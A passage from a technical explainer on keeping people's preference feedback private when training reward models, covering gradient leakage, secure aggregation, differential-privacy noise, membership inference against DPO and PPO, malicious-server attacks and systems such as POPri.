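Since p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the factor p − y is negative if Ana chose B and positive if she chose A. For example, in a model with two features where x = (0.6, −0.5) and p = 0.27, her phone sends −0.73x, or (−0.438, 0.365), if she chose B, and 0.27x, or (0.162, −0.135), if she chose A. Anyone who has the two answers can compute x, check whether the gradient points in the same direction as x or the opposite one, and determine her label.

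Clipping the gradient shortens it without changing its direction, so it doesn't hide the label. Changing the model's weights θ doesn't hide it either, because the gradients for the two possible labels differ by exactly x for any θ. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a simple form of DPO and extends it to linear reward models, to study attackers who deliberately flip labels.

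An observer who doesn't have the answers still learns the direction of x, up to its sign, and can test guesses about the conversation against it. If the phone trains all the layers of a large model, the gradient contains much more information. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes the general attack, where the observer searches for an input whose gradient matches the one the phone sent. The paper's experiments use images, but other researchers have recovered text.

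### What an exact sum reveals

Secure aggregation hides Ana's separate gradient, but without noise the sum can still give her away.

In the linear case, the server receives the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ over the comparisons. An operator that generated the answers knows every xᵢ. If none of these vectors is a weighted sum of the others, only one set of factors pᵢ − yᵢ produces the total, and the operator can find it with linear algebra. A thousand comparisons in a model with 4,096 weights would usually meet this condition, unless many of the answers were near-duplicates. Provided the phones don't round their numbers too coarsely, the operator can then recover all thousand labels from the exact sum.

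An attacker can also succeed with less information. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a curious server could tell from a single exact sum which of two known candidate updates a user had sent. The server could simulate what typical users send but did not know the other users' updates. With 60 to 90 users and a model of only 210 parameters, trained on census-type records, it could keep both false positives and false negatives down to about 0.5%. Ngo and colleagues chose the two updates to be as easy to tell apart as possible, which is the right test for a guarantee meant to cover everyone, but a typical user's update would be harder to identify.

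Their explanation is that the other users' updates act as noise, but don't add enough of it when the updates are long. In their approximation, the two most distinguishable updates are at least 2√(d/n) standard deviations apart, where d is the length of an update and n is the number of other users. For a reward model with 4,096 weights and 1,000 users, that is about 4 standard deviations, and the server would guess wrong about which of the two a user sent about 2% of the time. With 10,000 users, the distance falls to 1.3 and the error rate rises to about 26%. If the phones train all 7 billion parameters of a language model, the distance is about 1,700 even with 10,000 users.

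Other research is more favourable because it measures average leakage. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measures how much information the sum contains about one user's data, but warns that secure aggregation alone can fail to provide DP. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) reports that this average leakage shrinks as more users take part. The same paper notes that the average measure gives no worst-case guarantee, which people with unusual preferences need most.

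Averaged gradients can leak the training text itself. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 80.2% of other participants' sentences exactly. Their attacker is an ordinary participant who follows the protocol. The server sends everyone the model before and after each step, and the attacker works out the average gradient from the difference between the two versions. In one test, four participants trained on 32 short movie-review sentences each, and the attack recovered 100 of the 128 word for word.

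The result depends on several conditions. The participants trained every parameter of the model on ordinary text, using plain averages with no noise. The attack worked best on models with a parallel-residual layer design and recovered far fewer sentences from GPT-2, whose layers are designed differently. It succeeded on batches with up to four times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the model's hidden dimension, the length of its internal vectors, but recovery fell towards zero with much larger batches. If 10,000 phones each contributed one comparison of 200 tokens, the batch would have almost 500 times as many tokens as a hidden dimension of 4,096, so this attack would probably recover nothing. Shrikanth and colleagues did not test it on preference training.

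Clipping made no difference to the attack, while every level of random noise tested stopped it. However, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, developed an attack that can withstand some noise. They tested it on participants' individual updates after adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.001. An older attack recovered almost nothing, but theirs still achieved a word-overlap score above 70%. A developer therefore has to choose the noise level from the contribution limit and ε, because noise that stops today's attacks may not stop future ones.

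Another possible defence is to withhold rare entries. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a protocol in which the server learns an entry of the sum only if at least a set number of honest participants contributed to it. This would stop the server from reading Ana's vote on a pair that nobody else had judged. But the protocol shows the server which entries each participant filled in, which would reveal the questions Ana had considered.

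### What the trained model reveals

The finished model can also leak information about its training data. *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit working with NIST, distinguishes input privacy, which hides data during training, from output privacy, which limits what the trained model reveals. Secure aggregation provides only input privacy, so achieving output privacy requires adding noise during training.

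Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested whether an attacker can tell if a particular comparison was in the training data. The attacker has the prompt and both responses, and checks how much more probable each response is under the trained model than under an earlier version. If training raised the probability of the chosen response far more than that of the rejected one, the comparison was probably in the data. They measured success as the chance that a comparison from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

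| Mistral-7B trained on | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| IMDB movie reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |

DPO's direct use of the comparisons probably explains most of the gap on Stack Exchange. The movie-review task was so easy that the model learned the general rule almost at once, and memorising examples would have helped little. On Stack Exchange, the safer method, PPO, was also at least as useful, since it earned the higher reward score.

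Training a separate reward model therefore seems to reduce this risk. But the near-chance results for PPO show only that these attacks failed on the language model. They do not guarantee that other attacks would fail, and they do not apply when a developer publishes the reward model itself. The attack also requires the earlier version of the model, which outsiders have for many open models but not for most commercial ones.

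### Who might be looking

The attacks above involve different people with different access, and no single tool stops them all.

| Adversary | What it can do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Curious server | Follow the protocol and study everything it receives | Secure aggregation for each report, DP noise for the sum |
| Colluding devices | Pool what they know, and leave out their noise | Larger noise shares on honest devices |
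| Malicious server | Change the model, drop users, or fill a shard with fake devices | Checks on the device, signatures, proof that devices are real, or local DP |
| Users of the released model | Query it or inspect its weights | DP noise during training |

Colluding devices call for the same remedy as dropouts in the heatmap protocol, which is to add extra noise. *DP-Hype* (2025), which uses securely summed votes to choose training settings, proposes this to make up for participants who leave out their share of the noise.

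A malicious server is much harder to stop. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed that such a server can learn about individual users' data no matter how many users take part, even if the cryptography is perfect. It can send different users different models, chosen so that everyone except Ana produces an update of zero and the sum equals Ana's update.

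DP noise still protects Ana from this trick if the other phones are honest, because the guarantee holds whatever their updates contain. But her phone must calculate its own contribution limit and noise rather than rely on the server's figures. In *Distributed HDMM* (2025), a system for answering statistical queries, participants calculate the sensitivity themselves, so the result satisfies DP even if the server chooses the queries maliciously.

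Fake devices remove the protection that comes from other people's noise. Suppose the server puts Ana's phone in a shard with 9,999 devices it controls. The masks cancel, and the server subtracts what its own devices sent, leaving Ana's vector plus her own tiny share of the noise. Since that share is usually zero, the server would almost always read her vote correctly.

Larger noise shares can make up for dishonest phones only up to a point. If the design assumes that just 1% of a shard is honest, each phone must add 100 times the normal variance, and the noise in a fully honest shard then has 10 times the necessary standard deviation. If Ana's phone may be the only honest one, it has to add all the noise itself, which is local DP. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) demonstrates an attack that uses fake devices against a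 system with both secure aggregation and distributed DP. It concludes that people should take part only if they trust the server or use local protection such as local DP.

Some protocols also let a malicious server isolate one user without fake devices. *OPA* (2024) describes an attack in which the server replaces every input except one with zero, and requires digital signatures to prevent it. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) combines secure server hardware with checks by participants' devices, but acknowledges that the server could choose fake devices for the checks. Hardware attestation and public logs can show which program a server runs, but someone still has to verify that the other participants are real.

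### Facts that stay visible

Differential privacy does not hide facts about people in general, so a reward model trained without Ana's data may still predict her choice correctly. An attacker's correct guess about a label is therefore evidence of a leak only if the attacker does better than a model trained without that person's data.

The server still sees that Ana's phone took part, which matters when phones are invited based on what they hold. If the server invites only phones that hold feedback on mental-health questions, joining the shard reveals the topic of Ana's feedback. Phones with nothing to report could also join and send masked zeros with their share of the noise. The server could not tell them apart from the others, but this would add network traffic for people who have no feedback to give.

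## Counting votes on a shared set of responses

The heatmap protocol needs many people in each cell. A developer can arrange this for preferences by having users vote on a shared set of responses. The server sends every phone the same numbered list of prompts, each with two responses, and each user reads one pair and picks the better response. The phone records the vote in a vector with an entry for each pair, and the noise shares and secure aggregation work as before. The server receives only a noisy total for each pair.

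The developer wrote all the prompts and responses, so Ana's question about her diagnosis never enters this system. Her phone only has to hide which pair she judged and how she voted.

### One counter or two

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measure infection rates by keeping two counts for each region. Votes can be counted the same way, with one counter for answer A and one for answer B. The alternative is a single signed counter, in which a vote for B adds 1 and a vote for A subtracts 1. Modulo m, −1 becomes m − 1, and the server treats totals in the upper half of the range as negative. With 10,000 phones, the total lies between −10,000 and 10,000, so 16-bit integers are large enough.

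| | Two counters | One signed counter |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's vote for B | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Change if Ana joins or leaves | 1 | 1 |
| Change if Ana switches from A to B | 2 (1 in each counter) | 2 |
| Noise in the margin at ε = 1 | 1.92 | 1.36 |
| Shows how many people voted | Yes, approximately | No |

The signed counter gives a more accurate margin because the server doesn't have to subtract one noisy number from another. But a margin of 20 means something different with 100 voters than with 10,000, so if users can skip pairs, the developer needs two counters to estimate the turnout.

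As with locations, the guarantee is weaker against someone who already knows that Ana voted on a pair. Adding or removing her vote changes the signed total by 1, but flipping it changes the total by 2, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for whether she voted gives only ε = 2 for how she voted. To get ε = 1 for how she voted, the phones would have to set the sensitivity to 2, which would raise the noise from 1.36 to 2.80.

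### How many pairs can 10,000 people judge?

Suppose 10,000 users cast one vote each at ε = 1, with signed counters and add-or-remove privacy, and that 60% of people prefer B on every pair. The sampling error in the table comes from asking a few people instead of everyone.

| Pairs | Votes per pair | Expected margin | Sampling error | Noise | Chance that the total favours B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
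| 100 | 100 | 20 | 9.8 | 1.36 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 3.1 | 1.36 | 72% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.36 | 59% |

(The last column splits ties evenly.)

The noise is negligible with 100 pairs, but with 5,000 it is more than three times the expected margin. Even without noise, though, two votes would identify the more popular answer only 60% of the time.

A reward model learns from all the pairs together, so it can use totals that are too noisy to show which response voters prefer in any single pair. Comparing the variances of the sampling error and the noise gives a rough estimate of how much of the votes' information the noise destroys. The loss is about 2% with 100 pairs and about half with 5,000. With a million pairs, the 10,000 votes would carry only about as much information as 50 votes counted without noise.

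Training on the totals is simple. Let n be the number of votes on a pair, b the number for B, and p the reward model's predicted probability of B. The loss is

L = −b log p − (n − b) log(1 − p),

and its derivative with respect to the difference between the two scores is np − b. The count b enters this derivative only as a subtraction, so noise that averages zero doesn't push the training in either direction on average. Since this is post-processing, the developer can train reward models of any size on its own servers without contacting the phones again.

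A developer with more users can collect votes on more pairs, provided each shard gets different pairs. Suppose 500,000 people vote in 50 shards. If every shard gets the same 5,000 pairs, each pair collects 100 votes, but the noise from the 50 shards adds up to 9.6, about as much as the sampling error. If each shard gets its own 100 pairs, each pair still collects 100 votes, but the noise is only 1.36.

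### People rarely ask the same question

People already compare answers to their own prompts, and a developer would like to count those comparisons too, but the prompts rarely match. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 of these comparisons from May to December 2024. On a typical day, about 75% of the prompts did not resemble any prompt from an earlier day.

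The repeated prompts are mostly of little use. About 2% of all prompts were some version of "hi", and others were popular test questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". Many repeats within a day came from one person sending the same prompt to several pairs of models, so the extra votes came from the same voter. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that 99.9% of distinct prompts had occurred at most 25 times. About a thousand prompts were more common, and they were mostly greetings.

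Other researchers emphasise how often prompts repeat. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found high rates of duplicate prompts in Arena data, within and between months. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) identified one prompt template that appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. These findings are compatible with Arena's, because a few prompts can recur constantly while most occur once. A reward model trained only on the recurring prompts would be trained largely on greetings and riddles.

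Two people who send the same prompt will rarely vote in the same cell, since the model usually writes new responses each time. For two people to vote on the same pair, the provider would have to store two responses to a popular prompt and show that pair to everyone who sends it.

Listing the cells is also a problem. *Federated Heavy Hitter Recovery under Linear Sketching* (Gascón, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of web addresses up to 100 characters long. There are 256^100 possible strings of that length, so no phone could send a vector with an entry for each, and prompts can be much longer. A shorter list of the prompts people typed would have to include Ana's question, and sending that list to other phones would reveal her question.

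### Giving everyone the same prompts

The most reliable fix is to count votes only on shared prompts, not personal ones. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, uses 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and treats each country as one participant. All participants answer the same questions, so the totals are easy to compare.

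But people then judge answers to questions they didn't ask. Ana knows whether advice about disclosing bipolar disorder would work at her company, but she may have no basis for judging an answer about fixing a boiler. Voting also takes more effort than a click during a conversation, so the people who take part may be unusual. And if none of the developer's responses is any good, voters can only choose the least bad one.

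A developer could at least make the shared prompts resemble real ones. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate artificial text from the texts on people's phones without collecting them. Each phone turns its text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then reduces the embedding to fewer dimensions and finds which box of a randomly positioned grid the result falls in. Two servers that do not share data with each other help count the texts in each box. Phones whose texts fall in crowded boxes then contribute their embeddings to a noisy average for each box, and a language model turns each average into text.

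Phones take part in only two short phases, and the results on four datasets were comparable with those of the best method that relies on a trusted collector. The system is designed to avoid producing text close to anything rare. This protects Ana, but it also means questions like hers would seldom appear on the ballot.

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) goes further and generates artificial comparisons, including the responses and labels. It starts from a dataset of real comparisons already collected, so it solves the problem of releasing that data but not of collecting it.

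### Grouping prompts by topic

Another fix, based on the adaptive tree, is to merge rare prompts into larger topics until each topic has enough voters. Ana's question might count under "mental health at work" or, if that topic has too few voters, under "employment".

Votes on different pairs of responses can't be meaningfully added together. Ana's answer B advised discretion. Ben may have asked a similar question but seen the two kinds of advice in the opposite order, so that his answer B advised disclosure. The total votes for B would not show which advice people prefer. Merging squares on a map does not cause this problem, because a person in the small square is also in the large one.

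A topic total makes sense if everyone compares the same two options. For instance, the phones could report whether an answer from model X beat one from model Y on programming questions. Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2025) found in *Arena Explorer* that Claude did better than Gemini on programming prompts but worse on creative writing. Counts like these can help a developer choose between two models, but a reward model can't learn from them what made any particular answer good.

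The topics also have to be defined, and unlike a map's squares, they depend on the embedding model used. Tang and colleagues grouped about 52,000 prompts by their embeddings, had a language model name the groups, and repeated the process on the names to get broader categories. When they switched to a different embedding model, the categories changed noticeably. With one model, AI questions fell under programming, and with the other they had their own category.

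If the topics come from private conversations, finding them also uses privacy budget, which leaves less for the votes. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains that a single conversation can shift the centre of an ordinary cluster enough to reveal information about that conversation. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds noise when it finds the clusters, when it measures their sizes, and when it counts keywords to describe them. The total ε is the sum over these three steps, and the system skips clusters that appear too small. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google applying Urania to real conversations about generating images, so private topic discovery is practical. But Urania uses central DP, with the conversations already on the company's servers.

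### Compressing the list

A sketch is a short summary used in place of a very long vector. Each phone uses a public formula to assign its item to a few positions in a small table, and secure aggregation adds the tables together. The server then uses the sum to work out which items were common.

Gascón and colleagues use a type of sketch that lets the server list the items and their exact counts, as long as the sketch's table is large enough for all the distinct items. To keep the table small, each phone randomly leaves out rare items before filling it in. In one test, this method needed about a tenth as much communication as an older type of sketch to reach the same accuracy.

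A sketch solves the problem of an unbounded list but doesn't add voters. The method aims to recover items that occur at least a chosen number of times and to discard those that occur less than a tenth of that number, so almost all personal prompts would disappear. To keep them, the developer would need a table with room for thousands of different prompts, and every phone would have to send a table of that size. Gascón and colleagues also left differential privacy to future work. Without it, a rare prompt that isn't randomly omitted could appear word for word in the server's list.

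### Voting on what the answers are like

Phones could also describe each comparison in terms that apply to any prompt. The developer would publish a list of general attributes, such as "shorter", "more cautious" or "recommends seeing a professional". A small model on Ana's phone would identify how her chosen answer differed from the rejected one and add 1 or −1 to the matching counters. Neither her prompt nor the answers would leave the phone.

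Such a list can be short. For Urania's keyword counts, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from about 200. If 10,000 users each cast five signed votes on 200 attributes, each attribute gets 250 votes on average. A 60/40 split gives a margin of 50, with a sampling error of about 15. The sensitivity is 5, so at ε = 1 the noise is about 7. Both are well below the margin, so sparsity is no longer a serious problem.

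The votes don't record the reason for a choice. If Ana picked an answer because it was correct and it also happened to be short, her phone votes for brevity. When correct answers tend to be short, the totals can't show which of the two qualities people preferred, and correctness is particularly hard for a small model on a phone to recognise. The list also excludes any quality the developer didn't think of.

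Counting attribute votes is the same as taking one training step on a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of these attributes, with all weights starting at zero. The model initially gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, so the gradient (p − y)x from the previous section is −x/2 if Ana chose B and x/2 if she chose A. Her attribute votes are this gradient multiplied by −2. Further training steps could begin to separate the effects of brevity and correctness.

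### Phones that vote on synthetic text

The designs described so far ask people to judge answers. In several other systems, the phone instead compares synthetic text with text it already holds, so the user doesn't have to do anything.

Apple uses a version of this to find out what people's emails are about. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes the method. Apple generates many artificial messages, such as an invitation to play tennis at 11:30 the next day, and sends their embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and reports which artificial message is closest. Apple can then use the messages chosen most often as training or test data. It can also generate variations of them, for example by replacing tennis with football, and poll devices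 again.

The protection appears to be local DP. Apple writes that a device may send its true answer or a random one, and that hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it. Apple is describing short prompts for Genmoji, its custom emoji, but says that the email poll uses the same systems. This account doesn't name the model of DP or give an ε. Apple's older article *Learning with Privacy at Scale* states that its system for learning from device data relies on local DP. If the poll does too, it needs no secure aggregation but has the larger errors of local DP.

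Researchers call the general method Private Evolution. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) describes it as a loop in which each private text votes for the nearest synthetic text, the system adds Gaussian noise to the totals, and the winners become the basis for the next generation. Every vote is a vector with a single 1, as in the heatmap protocol. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) points out a drawback of such votes. Replacing one private text with another either changes nothing or moves a whole vote, however similar the two texts are.

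### POPri: from private scores to preference pairs

*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of polling with DPO. Its system, POPri, is the most similar existing system to a shared ballot for preference training. POPri is designed to train a small language model for phones on text that resembles what people write, while their own text stays on their devices.

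Each round of the main experiments worked as follows:

1. The server used LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to write ten responses to each of 1,800 prompts, and sent embeddings of all 18,000 to the participating devices, or clients.
2. Each client scored every response by its average similarity to the client's own texts. It then scaled the list of 18,000 scores down to a total length (the square root of the sum of squares) of at most 1.
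3. Each of the L clients added Gaussian noise with variance σ²/L to every score and submitted the list to secure aggregation. The noise in the sum had variance σ².
4. For each prompt, the server took the response with the highest total as the chosen one and the fifth-highest as the rejected one. It trained LLaMA on these 1,800 pairs with DPO and began the next round.

Finally, the server generated a large synthetic dataset and trained the small model on it. The privacy unit is all the data one client holds. The contribution limit in step 2 keeps the sensitivity at 1, however many texts a client has.

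The fifth-ranked response worked better as the rejected example than the last-ranked one. The model learns little from a very poor response, while noise can easily swap two responses that are close together at the top.

Scoring every response also avoids the sparsity of single votes. With nearest-neighbour voting, often none of the ten responses to a prompt received a vote, so the noise decided which one the server chose. With similarity scores, every response gets a total. If a client's 18,000 scores are all about equal, the limit reduces each one to about 0.0075. Over the 72,000 clients in one experiment, each response's total would be about 540, compared with noise of 19.3 at ε = 1. The differences between responses are smaller than the totals, but in a test with ε = 7, the chosen response's actual score was higher than the rejected one's almost every time.

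Hou and colleagues measured how often the small model predicted the next token correctly. The table shows the results at ε = 1 on abstracts of biology papers and on speeches from the US, UK and Canadian legislatures.

| Training method | Biology abstracts | Speeches |
|---|---|---|
| No private data | 27.9% | 26.9% |
| Federated learning with DP (DP-FTRL) | 28.2% | 29.0% |
| Private Evolution | 31.1% | 27.0% |
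| POPri | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| Private data, no privacy protection | 41.5% | 35.7% |

Hou and colleagues state in their summary that POPri closes up to 58% of the gap between training with no private data and training with no privacy protection, compared with 28% for earlier synthetic-data methods and 3% for federated learning with DP. The 58% is for the biology abstracts, but the accuracies in the table give about 51%. On the speeches, POPri closed 40% of the gap and federated learning closed 24%, so POPri's advantage was much smaller there than in the summary's figures. Accuracy was almost the same at ε = 7 as at ε = 1, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from something other than the noise.

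POPri shifts most of the work from the phones to the server. In each round a client uploads 18,000 numbers, compared with 82 million if it trained the small model itself, and uses about 0.01 seconds of processor time instead of 4.8. The server needs almost four hours of processor time per round. Bao and colleagues object that clients have to take part in repeated, closely synchronised rounds, which is difficult when phones are often offline. POPri's noise shares make no allowance for dropouts, so a developer would have to enlarge them as in the heatmap protocol.

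The more basic limitation for collecting human feedback is that POPri's scores only measure how closely a response resembles the text on people's devices. A response can score high even if nobody read it or would have preferred it to another. A model trained on Ana's messages would learn to write like her, but she wanted the chatbot to give her good advice.

Her phone could instead compare each synthetic response with the answers she has chosen and rejected, and score it by how much more it resembles the chosen ones. That would turn her private comparisons into votes on a shared list without asking her to read anything. Hou and colleagues did not test this, and it would depend on embeddings that separate good advice from bad. "Tell the personnel department" and "don't tell the personnel department" are similar in subject and wording, so a small embedding model may give them nearly the same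 score.

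## Training a reward model from summed gradients

Counting votes requires many people to judge the same items, but people's own questions rarely match. A developer can avoid this problem by training the reward model on the phones, because all phones share the same model parameters. Ana's comparison about her diagnosis and Ben's about a broken boiler both become small changes to those parameters, which the server can add together. The prompts, answers and labels stay on the phones.

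But this list is usually much longer than a ballot. The noise has to cover every parameter, and training takes many rounds, each with its own privacy loss.

### One round, step by step

Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) describe a complete round in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*. As in ordinary federated learning, Ana's phone first trains the current model on her comparisons to compute an update. The table shows what happens to an update with only four numbers.

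| Step | Ana's numbers |
|---|---|
| Compute the update | (0, 0, −1.5, 0) |
| Clip its length to the contribution limit, here 1 | (0, 0, −1, 0) |
| Multiply by a scale factor, here 25 | (0, 0, −25, 0) |
| Flip some signs and rotate | (12.5, 12.5, −12.5, −12.5) |
| Round up or down at random | (13, 12, −12, −13) |
| Add integer noise | (15, 11, −12, −12) |
| Reduce modulo 65,536 | (15, 11, 65,524, 65,524) |

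Clipping limits how much each phone's update can contribute to the sum. The phone calculates the update's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds the limit c, the phone scales the whole update down to length c. The heatmap protocol limits the sum of absolute values instead, which would be wasteful here because Gaussian noise only has to be scaled to the Euclidean length, which can be much smaller. For example, a million entries of 0.001 have a Euclidean length of 1, but their absolute values add up to 1,000.

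The rotation spreads large entries over the whole list without changing the list's Euclidean length. Without it, the total for a single parameter could exceed the range of the integers and wrap around. All phones use the same publicly known rotation and random signs, so the server can undo them after adding the updates.

Random rounding can slightly increase the norm of the gradient. If the norm exceeds the limit, the phone rounds again, because the amount of noise needed for privacy depends on the norm after rounding.

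Secure aggregation then gives the server the total modulo 65,536. The server reads the upper half of the range as negative numbers, reverses the rotation and the sign changes, and divides by 25. This gives the sum of the clipped updates plus noise, which the server uses to adjust the model.

A finer scale reduces the rounding error but produces larger totals, so each number needs more bits. Suppose 6,500 phones train a million parameters with a noise multiplier of 5, meaning the noise in each entry of the sum has a standard deviation of five times the contribution limit. By Kairouz and colleagues' formulas, 16 bits are enough if the contribution limit is 1,000 rounding steps, but the noise has to be about 12% larger to cover the rounding. With 17 bits, the limit can be 2,000 steps and the extra noise falls to about 3%. In their simulations of adding up random vectors, 16-bit sums were nearly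 as accurate as sums with Gaussian noise added by a trusted collector.

### Integer noise from many phones

Kairouz and colleagues use the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives the integer k a probability proportional to e^(−k²/(2σ²)). The sum of several discrete Gaussians, unlike the sum of ordinary Gaussians, does not follow the same kind of distribution, so the privacy proof for a single discrete Gaussian does not cover the sum.

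The difference can be drastic when the shares are small. In the earlier example, 10,000 devices each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the devices used a discrete Gaussian with σ = 0.1, each share would have only about a 4 × 10⁻²² probability of being nonzero, so the total would almost certainly contain no noise.

The problem quickly becomes negligible as the shares get larger. Kairouz and colleagues bound the gap between the sum and a single discrete Gaussian. For 10,000 phones, 1,000 parameters and a noise multiplier of 5, the gap could increase the privacy loss by about 13% if each share has a σ of one rounding step. At 1.5 steps, the increase is less than a millionth. The phones therefore need to round finely enough that each share's σ is more than about one step.

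*The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) avoids the issue by using the Skellam distribution instead. A Skellam variable is the difference between two independent Poisson variables, which are random counts. Sums of Skellam variables follow the Skellam distribution exactly, so the shares add up correctly however small they are, as in the heatmap protocol. Standard software can generate Poisson variables, which reduces the risk that an engineer writes a faulty noise generator.

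Skellam noise has a slightly higher bound on the privacy loss than Gaussian noise of the same variance. In the example with a million parameters and 16 bits, the difference is less than one part in ten million. Skellam noise matched Gaussian noise in Agarwal and colleagues' tests on handwriting recognition and text prediction. A developer starting now would probably choose Skellam noise because it is simpler to analyse and implement.

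### Privacy loss over many rounds

A training run repeats this round hundreds or thousands of times. Adding up the epsilons would greatly overstate the total loss, so Kairouz and colleagues use zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). It measures the loss with a number ρ. For two datasets that differ by one user, let P and Q be the probabilities of the possible outputs. A method satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every α > 1,

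1/(α − 1) × log E[(P/Q)^(α − 1)] ≤ ρα,

where E is the average over outputs drawn from P. The definition limits how large the ratio P/Q can be on average, with larger values of α giving more weight to extreme outputs. For Gaussian noise with noise multiplier z, ρ is 1/(2z²). The losses from successive rounds simply add up, and the total converts back to ordinary DP:

ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

At z = 5, one round has a privacy loss of ρ = 0.02. The table shows the total loss for a phone that takes part several times, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

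| Rounds in which Ana's phone takes part | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 12.5 |

Over 100 rounds, zCDP gives ε = 12.5, compared with 107 from adding the per-round epsilons, but 12.5 is still a weak guarantee. The phones would need to add 10 times as much noise to bring ε down to 1.1 over 100 rounds.

Limiting repeat participation is a more efficient solution. If each phone takes part in only one of the 100 rounds, Ana's privacy loss is the loss from a single round, because everything the server later does with that round's total is post-processing. The developer then needs 650,000 phones to fill 100 rounds of 6,500. Each phone can count its own rounds and stop joining at the agreed limit, so its owner doesn't have to trust the server to keep count.

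When there are few users, it is hard to avoid using the same ones repeatedly. In Agarwal and colleagues' handwriting test, each round used 100 of 3,400 simulated users and training took 1,500 rounds, so the average user took part 44 times.

Some accounting methods assign a lower privacy loss when the server chooses phones at random, because an observer can't tell whether Ana was in a given round. Hou and colleagues, for instance, include the fraction of sampled clients in the privacy calculation for POPri. This reduction is valid against someone who sees only the finished model, but not against a curious server that has a record of which phones took part. The guarantee against the server therefore has to use the number of rounds Ana actually took part in.

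As with votes, the guarantee protects what Ana contributed less strongly than whether she took part. Replacing her update can change the sum by up to twice the contribution limit, which multiplies ρ by four. At z = 5, one round then has an ε of 2.2.

### How model size affects the noise

Suppose again that 6,500 phones each send an update of length c and that the noise multiplier is 5. The sum is longest when all the updates point in the same direction, which gives a length of 6,500c. The noise has a standard deviation of 5c in each of the d entries, so its typical length is 5c√d. The largest possible signal divided by the typical noise is therefore

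6,500 / (5√d).

This is about 41 for 1,000 parameters, 1.3 for a million and 0.41 for ten million. The next table applies the formula to three ways of training a reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

| Part the phones train | Parameters | Largest signal ÷ noise | Upload per round at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | 4,096 | 20 | 8 KB |
| Low-rank adapters | 4.2 million | 0.63 | 8.4 MB |
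| Whole model | 7 billion | 0.016 | 14 GB |

The scoring head, the weighted sum of features described earlier, has by far the best ratio and is the easiest part to train on a phone. If a cloud chatbot wrote the answers, its server can send each answer's features with it, so the phone only has to do logistic regression. But the head can learn only preferences that the existing features capture.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) adjust a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones. At rank 8, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The table assumes adapters on two matrices in each of LLaMA's 32 layers. Adapters can change how the model represents a text, but the phone still has to store and run the whole model to train them.

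Averaging adapters on the server also introduces an error. Suppose one phone's two factors are 1 and 1, and another's are 3 and 3. Their products are 1 and 9, which average 5, but averaging the factors first gives 2 × 2 = 4. Noise makes this worse because the noise in one factor multiplies the noise in the other. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) has each layer train only one factor at a time to address this, which raised accuracy by up to 7.5 percentage points on a set of language tasks. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) also alternates between the factors and smooths the updates. Both papers tested their methods on image and language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, rather than on preferences.

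### Why large models can still learn

Training can still succeed when the ratio is below one, because the noise is spread over all d directions and the useful signal lies in one of them. Along that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 5c, while the signal can be as long as 6,500c.

The noise in the other directions does harm only if moving the weights that way makes the predictions worse. For a small training step of size η, the noise raises the expected loss by about

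½ × η² × (5c)² × (sum of the loss function's curvatures in all directions).

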